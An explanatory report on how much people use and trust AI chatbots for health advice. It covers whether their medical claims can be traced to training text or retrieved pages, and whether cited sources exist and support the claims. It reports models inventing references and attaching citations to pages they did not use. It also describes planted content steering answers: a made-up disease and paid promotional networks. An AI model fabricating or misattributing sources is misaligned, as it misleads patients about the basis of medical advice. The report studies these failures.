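# Unclear sources and ambiguous answers in AI health advice, and how they affect trust

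## How many people ask chatbots about health, and do they trust the answers?

A health chatbot is a conversational AI system that people ask about symptoms, test results, medicines or other health topics. The term covers general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as products built for medicine. Each uses a language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever the user types. The user asks in ordinary words and gets a few paragraphs back, usually within seconds and often for free.

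A chatbot's answer to a health question can be hard to judge. The reader may be unable to see where a claim came from (its provenance), and even when a sentence ends with a link, the linked page may not contain the claim. The wording may also be ambiguous. For example, "this may cause some dizziness" does not specify how likely or how severe the dizziness is. Both problems affect trust, and trust affects whether somebody takes a tablet, waits another day or goes to hospital. Since people can trust a chatbot too much as well as too little, researchers need to find out whether people trust its right answers more than its wrong ones.

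### Use

The best counts come from the United States, where national surveys between October 2025 and June 2026 found that between a fifth and a third of adults ask chatbots about health. Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026) reports the lowest share. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports the highest, from a later Pew survey. Polls by the health-policy organisation KFF in late winter (KFF, 2026) and May (KFF, 2026) found shares in between, as did a Gallup survey reported in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese).

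| Survey | Fieldwork | US adults | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 20–26 October 2025 | 5,111 | Getting health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| Raynes and Maese | 27 October–22 December 2025 | over 5,500 | Having used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF, first poll | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Seeking physical or mental health advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
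| KFF, second poll | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | Using AI for health information and advice at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever using chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in how the questions were asked. In October, Pew asked how often people got health information from chatbots. In June, it first identified the 51% of adults who use chatbots at all, then asked them about eight purposes one by one, from working out the cause of a symptom to getting information they felt uncomfortable talking about (question wording in Pew Research Center, 2026). A list like this helps people remember, and a single yes was enough to count. The rise from 22% to 34% is therefore a poor measure of growth. KFF's polls are a better one because they have tracked the same thing over time. Monthly use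 rose from 17% of adults in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. Even in the later poll, 71% said they used AI for health only occasionally or never.

Older adults are less likely to ask chatbots about health. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 do so, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. They also found that four-year college graduates do so about twice as often as people who stopped at high school. The age gap may be closing. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found in its follow-up survey, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, that the biggest increases were among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users. In its earlier survey, four in ten adults aged 60 and over had never used AI for health information and did not plan to.

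People ask chatbots many questions they would otherwise ask a doctor. In the June Pew survey, a quarter of all adults said they used chatbots to figure out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Speed is the main attraction. Among people in KFF's first poll who had used AI for health, 65% said getting quick or immediate information was a major reason, while 19% cited the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason and 18% cited the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. Only 18% said a major reason was that the information was as reliable as a provider's.

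For most people, chatbots supplement older sources of health information. In the same poll, 80% had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68% from a search engine. YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn to AI first. But search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their results, so some of that 68% will have read AI health advice without seeking it. Surveys that ask people whether they use AI probably miss some of this exposure.

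### One answer in place of a page of results

A traditional search for "chest pain after eating" returns a list of pages. Each entry shows the name of a site and sometimes a date, so the reader can tell a hospital from a discussion forum or a seller of antacids before opening anything. The list may also show disagreement, with one page giving reflux as the likely cause and the next advising the reader to call an ambulance. A chatbot gives a single answer, which omits the publisher, author, date and any commercial interest unless the system adds citations, and may also omit the disagreement. Alon and Levkovich (2026), in *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, describe how attention then shifts to how clear, coherent and specific the answer is, and how confident it sounds. An answer that gives the wrong dose can have all of these qualities.

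### Trust, reliance and well-founded trust

Trust is a person's attitude that they can depend on a system or an answer. Someone who thinks chatbots are usually right about medicines trusts them, even if they never ask one. Reliance is what a person does with an answer, such as following it, ignoring it or checking it. PBS interviewed an assistant principal, who sometimes works up to 70 hours a week, about asking ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot whether an ailment needs a doctor's appointment or she can keep an eye on it herself. If she stays at work because of the reply, she is relying on it, whatever she thinks of chatbots in general.

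Trust is well founded when readers trust right answers more than wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets eight right. If one reader believes all ten answers and another doubts all ten, neither has well-founded trust, because their trust does not vary with whether an answer is right. A third reader who believes the eight right answers and hesitates over the other two does have well-founded trust. Asking people "how much do you trust chatbots?" in a survey does not show whether their trust is well founded.

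Too much trust can do harm when wrong reassurance keeps a sick person at home. In the Gallup survey, 14% of those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days said that its advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider. Nobody established how many of those visits were necessary. Raynes and Maese project the share to 14 million adults, which seems inconsistent with their own finding that a quarter of adults have ever used AI for health, since 14% of that quarter is about 9 million. In addition, 11% of recent users said they had received advice they believed was unsafe. That figure would leave out a more worrying group, the people who received unsafe advice and trusted it.

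Too little trust can also do harm. A person who dismisses a correct warning about a possible stroke loses time needed for treatment. In the Gallup survey, 46% of users said AI had made them more confident in talking to a provider, and 22% said it had helped them identify problems earlier. People who refuse to believe chatbots at all would miss these benefits. The loss may be greatest for people with few alternatives. Among recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year, 32% had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit. These benefits are self-reported, and a user who thinks a chatbot caught something early could be mistaken.

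### How far people trust the answers

The most detailed trust figures come from a December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults, reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026). Respondents rated how far they trusted information from chatbots and five other sources, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Each person answered for two of six topics, so each topic's figures rest on roughly 650 people. On health, 66.9% trusted chatbots at least somewhat. The shares for elections, legal matters, climate change and public services were similar, from 63.0% to 70.8%, but the share for advice on personal relationships was much lower, at 37.6%. On health questions, people trusted chatbots less than experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers, television and social media.

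These figures are probably too high for the country as a whole. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the population on age, gender and region. The participants were still unusually comfortable online, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of the UK public in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. Respondents who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.6 times other respondents' odds of trusting them on health, so a sample with too many users will also overstate trust.

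KFF found the same divide in the United States. Among adults who had used AI for physical health advice, 69% trusted AI tools a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Weighted by group size, that is about a third of all adults, half the British figure. Raynes and Maese found less trust even among users, who split almost evenly between trust (33%), distrust (34%) and neither. The "neither" option matters because many people who choose "a fair amount" or "somewhat" on one scale might well choose the middle of another.

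Many people trust chatbots on health to some degree, but few trust them strongly in the surveys that asked about it. In the UK, 18.0% trusted chatbots "very much" on health, and in the Gallup survey, 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of the information they got. In Pew's October survey, 18% of users rated chatbot health information extremely or very accurate, though nearly half found it very convenient, Healthcare Dive reported. By comparison, Pew found that 65% of people who get health information from providers rate it highly accurate. Users rated chatbots better on helpfulness. In Pew's June survey, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% less than that.

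None of these surveys compared people's trust with the correctness of the answers they had received, so we can't tell from them whether that trust was justified. KFF's May poll came closest by asking adults whether they were confident that they could tell true from false in health information from chatbots; 56% were and 44% were not. Confidence was higher among people who used AI for health at least monthly (69%) than among the rest (51%). This may reflect skill gained through practice or only familiarity, because the poll did not test whether people could tell true answers from false ones. The results are not directly comparable with KFF's 2024 finding that 56% were not confident, because the earlier question was about information from chatbots in general.

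### What puts people off, and what attracts them

The broadest source on the reasons behind these figures is a scoping review by Alon and Levkovich, published in September 2026. A scoping review maps the existing research on a subject without trying to combine the results into one estimate. Alon and Levkovich searched ten databases, most recently on 8 January 2026, and found 3,004 records, from which 27 studies qualified. Eleven were surveys, ten were qualitative studies (mostly interviews with small groups), and only two were experiments.

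Concerns about credibility were the most common barrier to use, appearing in 13 of the 27 studies in the review. People doubted whether answers were correct, worried about missing or unreliable citations, and hesitated most when they found no cues about accuracy or could not interpret them. The most common attraction, reported in 11 studies, was clear presentation, with simpler language, better explanations and more direct guidance than a list of links offers. Efficiency and easy access came next, with eight studies.

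The "13 of 27" figure counts studies that reported credibility as a barrier, not people who were concerned about it. An interview study with 30 patients and a survey of 400 adults each add one to the count, however strong or mild the concern was. Researchers are also more likely to find a theme when they look for it, and trust is a popular subject in this field. The 13 may be too high. Five of the references that the review gives for it are to works outside its 27 studies, including two earlier literature reviews. The references may be misnumbered, but as printed they support a count of eight. Credibility would then still be the most common barrier, but clear presentation would be a more common theme, because all 11 of its references are to studies in the review.

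The review gives stronger evidence about what researchers have neglected. Nineteen studies measured whether people intended or were willing to use chatbots for health. Six examined whether people check the answers, and four examined reliance. Only one, a 2024 US survey by Ayo-Ajibola and colleagues, recorded what people did afterwards, such as taking the answer to a physician, requesting a test or taking a medication. There is therefore much more evidence about people's attitudes than about their actions, which is where the harm or benefit would occur.

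In the review, people name missing and unreliable sources as a reason to distrust chatbots. Yet the polls show that about a third of American adults ask chatbots about health, and in KFF's poll most of those who ask trust the tools at least a fair amount. Doubters and users may partly be different people, as the gap between 69% and 18% suggests, though a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether use increases trust or trust leads to use. Convenience must also play a part. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach, and a chatbot is available when the surgery is closed. That would explain why people ask chatbots, but not why they believe answers whose origin they cannot see. The pollsters did not ask them what they based their trust on.

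## Where does a chatbot's medical claim come from?

Suppose someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The chatbot answers that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and strain the kidneys, so it's best to ask a pharmacist first. The same wording could come from the language model's training alone or from web pages that the chatbot found and gave to the model.

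### Answers from training

A developer trains a language model by having it predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text. Software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more likely. A drug leaflet, a pharmacology textbook and a forum post about ibuprofen all change the same weights, with no label to show which text caused which change. *DebugLM* (2026), which proposes a way to add such labels during training, says the link to the source is lost once the text has been turned into weights.

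When the user asks the lisinopril question, the model generates the warning from those weights, one token at a time, without consulting any document. The user does not see the texts that shaped the warning.

Users can rarely look up what text a chatbot was trained on. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge in language models, lists what developers disclose. Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion tokens from public online sources, with a cutoff of December 2023, so the training text would not include a drug warning issued in 2024. OpenAI gives no detailed breakdown of its sources.

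A few developers publish their training text. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched three such collections for 12 disputed medical claims. In one collection, Dolma, 61% of the documents that took a side on whether fluoride causes cancer supported the claim. For the claim that vaccines cause autism, the share was 31%, or an estimated 46,000 documents. The supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

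These shares seemed to affect the answers. None of the three tested models with open training text denied the fluoride claim or the claim that magnets treat arthritis, the two with the highest shares of supporting documents. Four general-purpose models denied disputed claims in 85% of answers when asked directly whether there was evidence for them, but in only 54% when the question assumed the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" These were small models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably handle famous myths better. But current models still learn from what people have written, which may differ from what the evidence shows.

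### Asking "where did you get that?"

A user who wants to check the ibuprofen warning might ask the chatbot for its source. If the chatbot did not run a search, it has no record to look up, so it generates a reply the same way it generated the warning. References follow a predictable pattern of authors, title, journal and year, which a model can complete whether or not the paper exists.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the model named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. It was lowest, at 10.2%, for Claude Opus 4.8, partly because that model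 declined to give a reference about half the time. Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only about half the time. When the list was wrong, usually the first author was correct and the others were invented.

The prompts in this test required a complete reference, which may have led the models to invent one more often than an ordinary question would. A chatbot that can search should also do better. A real reference would let readers check the claim, but it still would not show where the model got it. For example, the model might cite a genuine trial of ibuprofen in people with high blood pressure, although its warning about the drug comes more from hundreds of pharmacy leaflets.

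### Tracing an answer to its training text

Researchers who have the training text can search it for an answer's likely origins. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It keeps the longer and more unusual stretches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. Because the training text is indexed and sorted in advance, this takes about 4.5 seconds. The user sees highlighted phrases and can open the matching documents, often with the original web address.

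Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. The phrase "can increase the risk of kidney damage" might appear in thousands of leaflets, while the model learnt about lisinopril from pages that put it differently. Exact matching also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on software code and found that renaming identifiers broke up the matches, and that for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first. Paraphrased medical text probably causes similar trouble. Only someone with a model's full training text can run such a tool, which for most commercial chatbots means the company itself.

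Influence functions are an older method that does try to identify causes, by estimating how a model's output would change if developers retrained it without a particular document. Liu and colleagues think they require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens. Faster approximations exist, but *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier tests on large models did not verify that the highest-scoring documents contained the fact in question. *DataDignity* (2026) avoids this problem by training models on invented encyclopaedia articles, so the source of each fact is known. Its best method beat standard search techniques in 41 of 45 test conditions. However, a fact from one invented article is much easier to trace than a drug warning that thousands of pages repeat, and such a warning may have no single source.

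### Answers from a search

With retrieval, the chatbot looks up documents when the user asks a question. The process varies by product but usually has four steps.

| Step | What happens | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | The system turns the question into one or more search queries | Sometimes the queries |
| Selecting | Software ranks the results and picks out short passages | Rarely the pages it passed over |
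| Writing | The model receives the question and the passages together and generates an answer | The answer, but not which parts come from the passages and which from training |
| Linking | The system attaches links to sentences or paragraphs | The links, but not whether the linked pages affected the answer |

The retrieved passages add to what the model learnt in training but do not replace it. In the lisinopril answer, the blood pressure warning could come from a retrieved hospital page and the kidney warning from the model's training, with a single link after both.

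Some systems add links only after the model has written the whole answer, by searching for pages that match it. In *MedCite* (2025), a model answered medical questions without citations, and the system then searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for papers to cite. The paper favors this method over having the model write references from memory, which were hard to check. Other systems retrieve passages first and have the model insert links as it writes. Readers generally cannot tell which method a chatbot uses.

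### Faithful citations

A faithful citation points to a document the model used to produce the claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions: the system must have retrieved the document for the model, the document must support the statement, and it must have causally affected the statement. A chatbot's warning about ibuprofen could link to a hospital page that meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because the model would have given the same warning whatever the page contained. Wallat and colleagues consider citations added after the answer unfaithful by design.

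A link to a page the model did not use is misleading because it suggests that the answer is based on the page and would have been different if the page had been different. A system that looks for pages matching a finished answer is also likely to leave out pages that contradict it. Even so, if the linked page contains the warning and comes from a competent hospital, it is just as good a reason to call the pharmacist whether or not the model used it.

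To test for unfaithful citations, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model that the company Cohere built for retrieval, added it to the end of another document and asked the question again. If the model then cited the altered document, it was probably matching words. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when they had chosen the document at random, 57% when it was relevant but not cited in the first answer, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

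The 55% figure is weak evidence. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model and asked what would have happened without the planted words. A document that the answer already cites for another reason will still be cited, so a high rate is expected unless researchers count only citations for the planted phrase. This problem does not affect the test on uncited documents, where Khan and Bhuyan found rates of 9% to 15% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but the models and scoring were different.

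*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used a more direct test. The researchers changed a fact, such as a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. A model that still gave the original version must have taken it from training. Across six small open models, this happened for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims tested. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims that did come from the passages, so a citation did not show where a claim came from. The rates depended on how far the researchers moved the date. One model gave the original date 4.6% of the time when they moved it by two to five years and 16.3% of the time when they moved it by more than a century. Ignoring an implausible page can be right, and in medicine it may prevent harm, but the answer should not then cite that page.

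van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran it with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs to find out which parts changed whether it added a citation. A good deal depended on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, and the part of the model's activity that represented the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. If other models work in a similar way, a page might attract a link largely because it mentions lisinopril.

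All of this evidence comes from general-knowledge questions, and mostly from models much smaller than those behind the popular chatbots. One hint from a product that many people use for health information comes from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews without sources earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with sources earned 39.2%. One explanation for the similar scores is that the model wrote most of its answers from training and the links were added afterwards. Agnoli and colleagues could not test this, and an overview that shows no links may still have drawn on a search.

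### Which sites chatbots cite

A reader who checks an answer is sent to the pages it links to, whatever role those pages played in producing it. Two other counts from 2026 can be compared with the one by Agnoli and colleagues. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, put 100 common health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and classified the 615 sources it cited. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, collected 1,920 responses to health queries from Google and from Baidu, China's largest search engine, across 12 countries.

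| Study | System | Date | Most cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacques and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.2 Pro | January 2026 | Wikipedia (10.7%), Mayo Clinic (9.9%), Cleveland Clinic (9.8%) |
| Zha and Chang | Google AI Overviews, US | May 2026 | YouTube |
| Zha and Chang | Baidu's AI summaries, China | May 2026 | Bohe, a medical information site, then Baidu's own encyclopaedia |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, US | September 2026 | US National Institutes of Health (12.5%), Cleveland Clinic (4.7%), Mayo Clinic (3.9%) |

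In the ChatGPT study, 75.7% of the sources came from what Jacques and colleagues call established institutions. These include hospitals, government agencies, professional associations and journals, but also news outlets and Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Without Wikipedia, the share is 65%. The rest were commercial health sites such as Healthline and the websites of individual practices, many of them dental. The researchers asked for sources and links in every question, so the study does not measure how often ChatGPT cites sources unprompted.

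Many of the cited pages would be hard for a reader to assess. Of the 615 pages, 64.7% named no author, 70.4% showed no statement of medical review, and 40.7% were undated or dated from before 2020. But a missing review statement doesn't reliably indicate low quality. Only 13.4% of the government pages and 11.4% of the journal articles had one, compared with 71.1% of the commercial pages. Journals have their own system of review, and commercial sites have more need to advertise that their content has been reviewed.

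Agnoli and colleagues left out all video links because their software could not score them, which would explain why the two Google studies seem to disagree about YouTube. The ranking lists YouTube as a single source, but its videos come from many channels. The channels that Google cited most belonged to hospital systems, led by Mass General Brigham with 53 citations, although The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel, had 20. Zha and Chang note that Google's parent company owns YouTube and could profit from the traffic.

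Agnoli and colleagues also compared the overviews with Google's ordinary results for the same questions. The overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results. Cleveland Clinic supplied 4.7% of the overviews' sources but 8.0% of the top results, and Britain's National Health Service supplied 1.5% and 3.1%. WebMD had a larger share in the overviews, at 2.0% compared with 1.4% of the top results. These differences may be partly because overviews with citations listed 8.5 sources on average, and a longer list reaches further down the rankings. In an earlier study, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) examined 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. They also found that health and wellness sites were the largest category of source.

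The links a user sees also depend on the language of the question, the Google product used, and chance. When Zha and Chang asked the same questions in Korean instead of English, the share of South Korean sources in Google's overviews rose from 2.7% to 36.4%. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that randomness strongly affects whether a given source appears, and that the source lists from Google's Gemini chatbot and its AI Overviews resembled each other less than either resembled those from ordinary search. Two people who ask about ibuprofen and lisinopril on the same day may therefore get different pages to check.

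### Retracted papers, AI-written pages and paid placement

Training and retrieval both draw on whatever people publish, including false claims. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a Swedish researcher, demonstrated this with bixonimania, an eye condition she made up. Smithsonian Magazine reported that her team published two blog posts and two research reports about it in early 2024, and that chatbots later described the disease as real. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said she had not expected the reports to end up in language models because they were preprints, which anyone can post without review. A patient who read about bixonimania in a chatbot's answer would have had no way to tell that one team had written all the literature on it.

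Retracted research is a related problem, because a paper can stay in the training text after its journal has withdrawn it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three offline models on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classed 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted. A chatbot with search can check for a retraction notice, but only if it is set up to do so.

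Chatbots can also add to the bad material. In an earlier audit of open-access biomedical papers, Topaz and colleagues flagged thousands of references that appeared to be fabricated, including 18 of the 30 in one paper on bladder surgery. So far there is little sign that models repeat these references. When the researchers gave models passages that had originally carried a fake reference, the models that fabricated a reference generally made up a new one.

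Nobody has a firm figure for how many of the health pages that chatbots cite were written by AI. Jacques and colleagues ran their 615 pages through a commercial detector, which classified about half and labelled 22.6% of those as AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and the pages it left unclassified may differ from the rest. An experiment in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) suggests why such pages can be hard to notice. Synthetic articles that combined material from real web pages had a correctness rate of 67%, compared with 38% for articles written without source pages. A search system could fill up with the more accurate kind for some time before its answers became obviously worse.

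Some companies also pay to have their names appear in AI answers, a service now sold as "generative engine optimisation". In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one network that publishes promotional articles for paying clients on sites where anyone can post. Across nine AI search engines, the network accounted for between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that could be retrieved, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed pages to it. On eight of the engines, 52% of answers named its clients, compared with 68% for the leading brands in the same categories. The network promotes many kinds of product, so these figures cannot be applied to questions about medicines. But ChatGPT was already citing medicine sellers in January, including the brand websites of Tylenol, Benadryl and Vicks.

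## Do the cited sources support the claims?

A link to Mayo Clinic after the ibuprofen warning shows the reader which site to open, but the page may not mention lisinopril. A source supports a claim if someone reading it would find the claim stated or clearly implied. Readers who want to check an answer depend on this support, since they check by opening the page and looking for the claim. A supported claim may still be false, because the page itself may be wrong. The citation may also be unfaithful, because the model may have generated the claim without using the page.

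### Four ways a citation can fail

If the chatbot gives one reference for its warning, the paper may not exist or the link may be dead. The link may also lead to a real page that doesn't address the warning, such as one on ibuprofen and asthma. Or the page may contradict the warning, for example with advice that people on lisinopril can take ibuprofen freely.

If a reader searches for a cited paper and finds nothing, that suggests the AI invented it. A dead link is weaker evidence, because websites move and delete pages, but most dead links from older models had probably never worked. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, looked up a sample of failed links in the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages, and found copies for 0% to 6.5% of them, depending on the model.

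An irrelevant source takes longer to detect, because the reader has to read the whole page to be sure the claim is missing. The site may also look impressive. Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, describe an answer about where to find sperm banks and fertility services. ChatGPT cited a US Food and Drug Administration page, but it was about tissue regulation and donor screening.

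Some citations are only partly wrong. *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, has a category for links to a source that contains the information but isn't the one named. If a chatbot gets one digit wrong in a DOI, the code that identifies a paper online, the reference can look right and the link can work but open the wrong paper.

A source can support a claim and still be a poor guide for the person asking. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats a source's usefulness to that person as a separate question, which depends on the source's date, study design and population. For example, a trial in healthy 25-year-olds could support a sentence about ibuprofen and the kidneys but be little help to a 70-year-old on lisinopril.

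### How SourceCheckup measures support

Checking support by hand is slow, and doctors' time is expensive. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used software called SourceCheckup to do most of the work. Their 2024 preprint, which tested an earlier set of models, describes the steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a medical web page and generates a question from it. The preprint used 400 pages each from Mayo Clinic, which writes for patients, UpToDate, which writes for doctors, and r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors questions.
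2. Each model under test receives the question, with a request for a short answer and a list of sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate statements. "Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and strain the kidneys" would become two.
4. The software downloads the text of every source whose link works.
5. GPT-4 compares each statement with each source in the same answer. Three statements and two sources make six pairs. A statement counts as supported if at least one of the sources contains the evidence for it.

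A language model may be a poor judge of other models' answers, so for the preprint three doctors tested GPT-4's verdicts by assessing 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's opinion and so easier to agree with. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors in 81% to 88% of cases, about as often as they agreed with one another. It was no more lenient towards its own answers, since it agreed with a doctor's verdicts on Claude's answers 89% of the time.

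The doctors also reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported in answers from the version with web search, and confirmed that 105 were unsupported. This is good evidence that the failures are real. It does not show how many failures GPT-4 missed, because the doctors reviewed only statements it had marked in this check.

Wu and colleagues could not always tell which source went with which statement, so they counted a statement as supported if any source in the answer supported it. This makes the results look better than a reader's experience would be. A reader who clicks the link beside a claim and finds no support there would count that as a failure, even if another link contained the evidence. The judge also has only two verdicts, so the rates do not separate statements that a source contradicts from those it doesn't mention.

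### What SourceCheckup found

The 2025 study covered seven models and 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

The preprint shows the two kinds of rate side by side for five older models. Only the first could search the web.

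| Model, January 2024 | Links that worked | Statements with support | Responses with support for every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

GPT-4 with search gave almost no broken links, but about three in ten of its statements were still unsupported. Only 4% of its working links led to pages that supported nothing in the answer, compared with 44% to 68% for the models without search. So the main problem was answers that went beyond relevant pages, rather than irrelevant pages. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have added material from its training to what it retrieved.

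The kind of question also made a large difference. For GPT-4 with search, the cited sources fully supported nearly 80% of responses to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, compared with around 30% for questions based on Reddit posts. A single page can often answer a question drawn from a Mayo Clinic page, but a Reddit post may describe three symptoms, two medicines and a mistaken assumption that no single page covers together. People who ask chatbots about their own health probably write more like the Reddit posters, so the averages may overstate how well the cited sources support the answers they get.

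### From single statements to whole answers

Sources can support most of a chatbot's statements but fully support a much smaller share of its answers. If an answer contains *n* statements and the sources support each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that they support all of them is *p*ⁿ. With eight statements per answer and a probability of 0.9 for each, the sources would fully support only about 43% of answers. To fully support 95% of answers, they would have to support 99.4% of statements.

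This calculation assumes that unsupported statements occur independently, and often they do not. For example, if 100 answers have eight statements each and 80 of the 800 statements are unsupported, 90% of the statements are supported. If each unsupported statement were in a different answer, only 20% of the answers would be fully supported. If the unsupported statements filled ten answers completely, 90% of the answers would be fully supported.

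GPT-4 with search made an average of 6.18 statements per response, and its sources supported 69.4% of them. The unsupported statements tended to cluster in the same responses. If statements had failed independently, about 10% of responses would have been fully supported, but 54% were. This is partly because over a fifth of responses listed no sources, so every statement in them counted as unsupported. If exactly a fifth listed none, and those responses were of average length, then about 87% of statements in the remaining responses were supported. With independent failures, 42% of those remaining responses would be fully supported, but the actual share would be about 68%. Some clustering therefore remains, and much of it is probably due to differences in question difficulty.

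Bad citations cluster within answers, so a reader who finds one has reason to be more suspicious of the others in the same answer. Finding a good citation is mildly reassuring about the rest.

Both rates give every statement equal weight, so an unsupported "drink plenty of water" counts the same as an unsupported dose. Longer answers are also more likely to fail on the response rate, because each extra statement could be unsupported. Gemini Pro had the lowest rate in the preprint although it averaged only 2.58 statements per response, so length does not explain its result.

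### Incomplete and incorrect references

Many studies check whether the references exist and have the right details, which is simpler than checking whether they support the claims. One of the best known is a 2026 audit by Tiller and colleagues in BMJ Open. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. Each chatbot answered 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, for 250 answers in all. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

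eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reported that the researchers also asked for ten scientific references for the closed questions, which often had one correct answer. The median completeness score was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. References to real papers lose points for missing details, so the score does not mean that 60% of the references were invented. Even a complete reference may cite a paper that does not support the answer.

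The audit is better known for its finding on the answers themselves. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were to open-ended questions. The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The questions could have affected the references too. If a question assumes a benefit that no trial has found, there may be no real papers to cite, and a model asked for ten is more likely to make some up.

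ScienceAlert noted that the audit tested the free chatbot versions available in February 2025, and that paid or newer versions might do better. BMJ Group does not report whether the chatbots could search the web, and web access can affect the quality of references more than the choice of model does.

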